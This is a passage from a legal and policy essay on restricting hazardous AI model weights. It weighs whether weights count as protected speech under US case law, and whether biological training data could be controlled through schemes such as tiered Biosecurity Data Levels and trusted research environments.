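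Treating weights as hazardous material would also hinder research. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that opening up each component of an AI system involves trade-offs both between policy goals and within them. Safety is one such goal, because restricting access to weights for safety reasons would also restrict safety research. Deeb and Roger showed that unlearning often leaves facts in the weights by retraining the models. If every model that might contain hazardous knowledge had the status of a hazardous document, only people with permission could run that kind of experiment. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) makes the broader point that open models have significant advantages for small organisations, including non-profits like the institute itself. A government could exempt approved researchers, but a large laboratory with lawyers would find it easier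 to get approval than a graduate student would.

Zhang and Henderson end their article by doubting whether restricting information is the right tool. Morland and Phillips both assembled what the government considered nuclear secrets from public sources, decades before chatbots. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if AI lets an average person do the same, governments might do better to concentrate on the steps that come after getting the information. Phillips drew a similar lesson in the 1970s, when he said he wanted to show the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium.

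### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment may also limit which test the US government can use. The claim that it protects weights goes back to 1990s disputes over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it, and the department refused. He sued, and a trial judge ruled that the program was speech, even in the form that only a machine can use.

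In 1999 an appeals court agreed with Bernstein on narrower grounds. It held that the First Amendment covered his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely. It did not rule on object code, the version that computers run. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding.

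In 2000, the appeals court in *Junger v. Daley* compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the government's interest justified the export rules on encryption, rather than striking the rules down itself. In 2001, another appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs could be speech between programmers, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the code made a computer do.

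In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights are closer to object code. Someone who knows a little Python can follow the program that creates a small model, but even an expert can't read the resulting list of numbers. Rozenshtein accepts that weights are in a sense a compressed version of the training data, and that the First Amendment may protect scientific data, but he argues that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something. He also borrows law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even though handing someone a new one may be the best way to explain it.

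Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. A ban on distributing weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, much as a ban on selling a video game would. He thinks this rarely matters because most people use models through the cloud. That argument is weaker for people who chose open weights because they can't use the cloud. For example, a hospital that can't send its records to another company couldn't use the model on them without the weights.

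Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect weights, which are instructions to a machine. Mark thinks it probably does protect a chatbot's answers as an extension of the user's own speech, and finds the listeners' rights argument for protecting them perhaps the most compelling. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, agree about weights and describe sharing them as conduct. On this view, the government could restrict weights more easily than a chatbot's answers, even though those answers are usually its reason for restricting the weights.

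Others think the protection extends further. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to show as a kind of editorial judgment. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, applies the same decision to a developer's choice of training data and guardrails. If that is right, a law requiring developers to leave certain documents out of the training data would raise a constitutional question before any weights existed.

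The New Jersey gun case is the newest appeals ruling on code. Defense Distributed, which publishes files for printing guns, argued that all computer code is protected speech. The court disagreed, holding that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. It also rejected the comparison of code to a musical score, because a score can't make anything happen merely by being written. A judge has to consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates. The company lost because its complaint gave too little of this information.

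Most of these factors count against weights, since people usually share them for others to run. But a researcher who publishes two small models so that colleagues can check a finding about data filtering is using weights to support a scientific claim. She would have a better case than a company distributing a product, even if the files were the same size and format.

The ruling may also help the government argue that weights can reveal secrets without being speech. The court pointed to earlier cases in which judges treated aeronautical charts as products, more like a compass than a book, even though the charts convey a lot of information. The comparison is limited because those judges were deciding whether people could sue over faulty charts, not whether a government may ban accurate ones.

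If weights are speech, the choice of test affects how strictly a court would review the law. A law that restricts speech because of its subject must survive strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The inheritance and retrieval tests look vulnerable because both depend on the subject of the information. A design or enablement test could be easier to defend if it concerned only what the software does, as the DVD law did. But officials would probably have to read a language model's answers to judge what it does, and Mark thinks a court could well find that this regulates content.

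Mark expects that the government could sometimes win even under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an American group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, because any support might free up their resources for violence. Mark compares this to releasing a dangerous open-weight model, which seems strained because the law in *Holder* concerned help to particular organisations, while a published model is available to everyone. Mark also mentions a 2008 case in which a defendant charged over the export of software for simulating nuclear reactions argued that code is speech, and the trial judge refused to dismiss the charges.

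A licensing system would raise a further problem because requiring permission before publication is a form of prior restraint. According to Mark, such a system normally needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. An unpublished letter like the one Anthropic received would have difficulty meeting at least the need for clear standards.

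No court has decided whether the First Amendment covers weights. During the Fable episode, thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, who wanted lawyers to look for the facts that would make the best test case. The gun case may provide a partial answer sooner. Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to hear it, and *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Court told New Jersey to respond.

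### Controlling the data before training

All four tests apply to weights that already exist. A government could instead control hazardous data before anybody trains a model on it. The most detailed proposal for doing so is the Biosecurity Data Levels scheme from Bloomfield and colleagues, which sorts biological data into five levels by how much the data might help a model learn to do something dangerous. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Levels 1 to 4 cover certain data about viruses. Level 1 would impose measures such as access logs and download limits, level 2 would add identity checks, level 3 would require approval for each use, and level 4 would require screening in advance.

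For the highest levels, researchers would work in trusted research environments. A scientist sends her code to a secure facility that holds the data, the code runs there, and only checked results leave. England already has such a system for health records, OpenSAFELY, but nobody has yet shown that the approach works for training large AI models. The ban on exporting raw weights would apply in these environments. An inheritance test seems much more reasonable here than for a chatbot, because it would affect only models deliberately trained on a small, labelled set of hazardous data.

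An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for both private companies and scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, get decisions within a guaranteed time and have a right of appeal. The proposal includes these safeguards because scientists have complained of slow and apparently arbitrary decisions under earlier systems, such as the one for genetic privacy. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this general kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

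The proposal depends on models learning abilities closely related to their training data, and there is some evidence that they do. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models can predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the scheme restricts most tightly. The Boston company's problem could therefore arise in biology too, and if models can learn enough from less sensitive data, the levels would need revision.

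The paper also argues that data controls could make it safer to publish weights. If a model was never trained on certain data and an attacker can't get that data, the attacker can't add the missing knowledge by retraining. This would be an advantage over unlearning, but the scheme covers only new data. It could protect measurements that laboratories have yet to make, but not the kind of viral sequences that restored some of Evo 2's missing ability, which anyone can already download.

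Another objection is that the controls might slow the response to an epidemic. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a companion article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), recommends lifting restrictions on relevant data during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a generally admiring commentary, expresses doubt that anyone could do this in time. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early laboratory work on how the virus enters cells and evades antibodies might have fallen into level 3 or 4. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

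An automatic exception would be faster, but it would open up the most sensitive data about a new virus just when the reasons for restricting it were strongest. Neither the commentary nor the original proposal resolves this conflict.

Jaime Yassif of NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, calls it an open question whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough or whether governments would also need to cover other biological data. Narrow controls might leave a model enough data to infer the rest, while broad ones would hinder ordinary medicine. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that researchers can still keep restricted data well organised and easy to find while limiting who may use it. International agreement would be harder, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their system will work in the long run only if every country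 with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) suggests controlling the finished tools instead, with stricter checks on users as a tool's risk rises. The two approaches could work together. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards for biological models, concludes that no single layer of protection is sufficient. It recommends checking where training data comes from and leaving out some sensitive sequences, but it relies mostly on controls outside the model, because a model that predicts DNA can't assess a user's intentions or refuse a request. Access controls do little about a tool that people have already downloaded.
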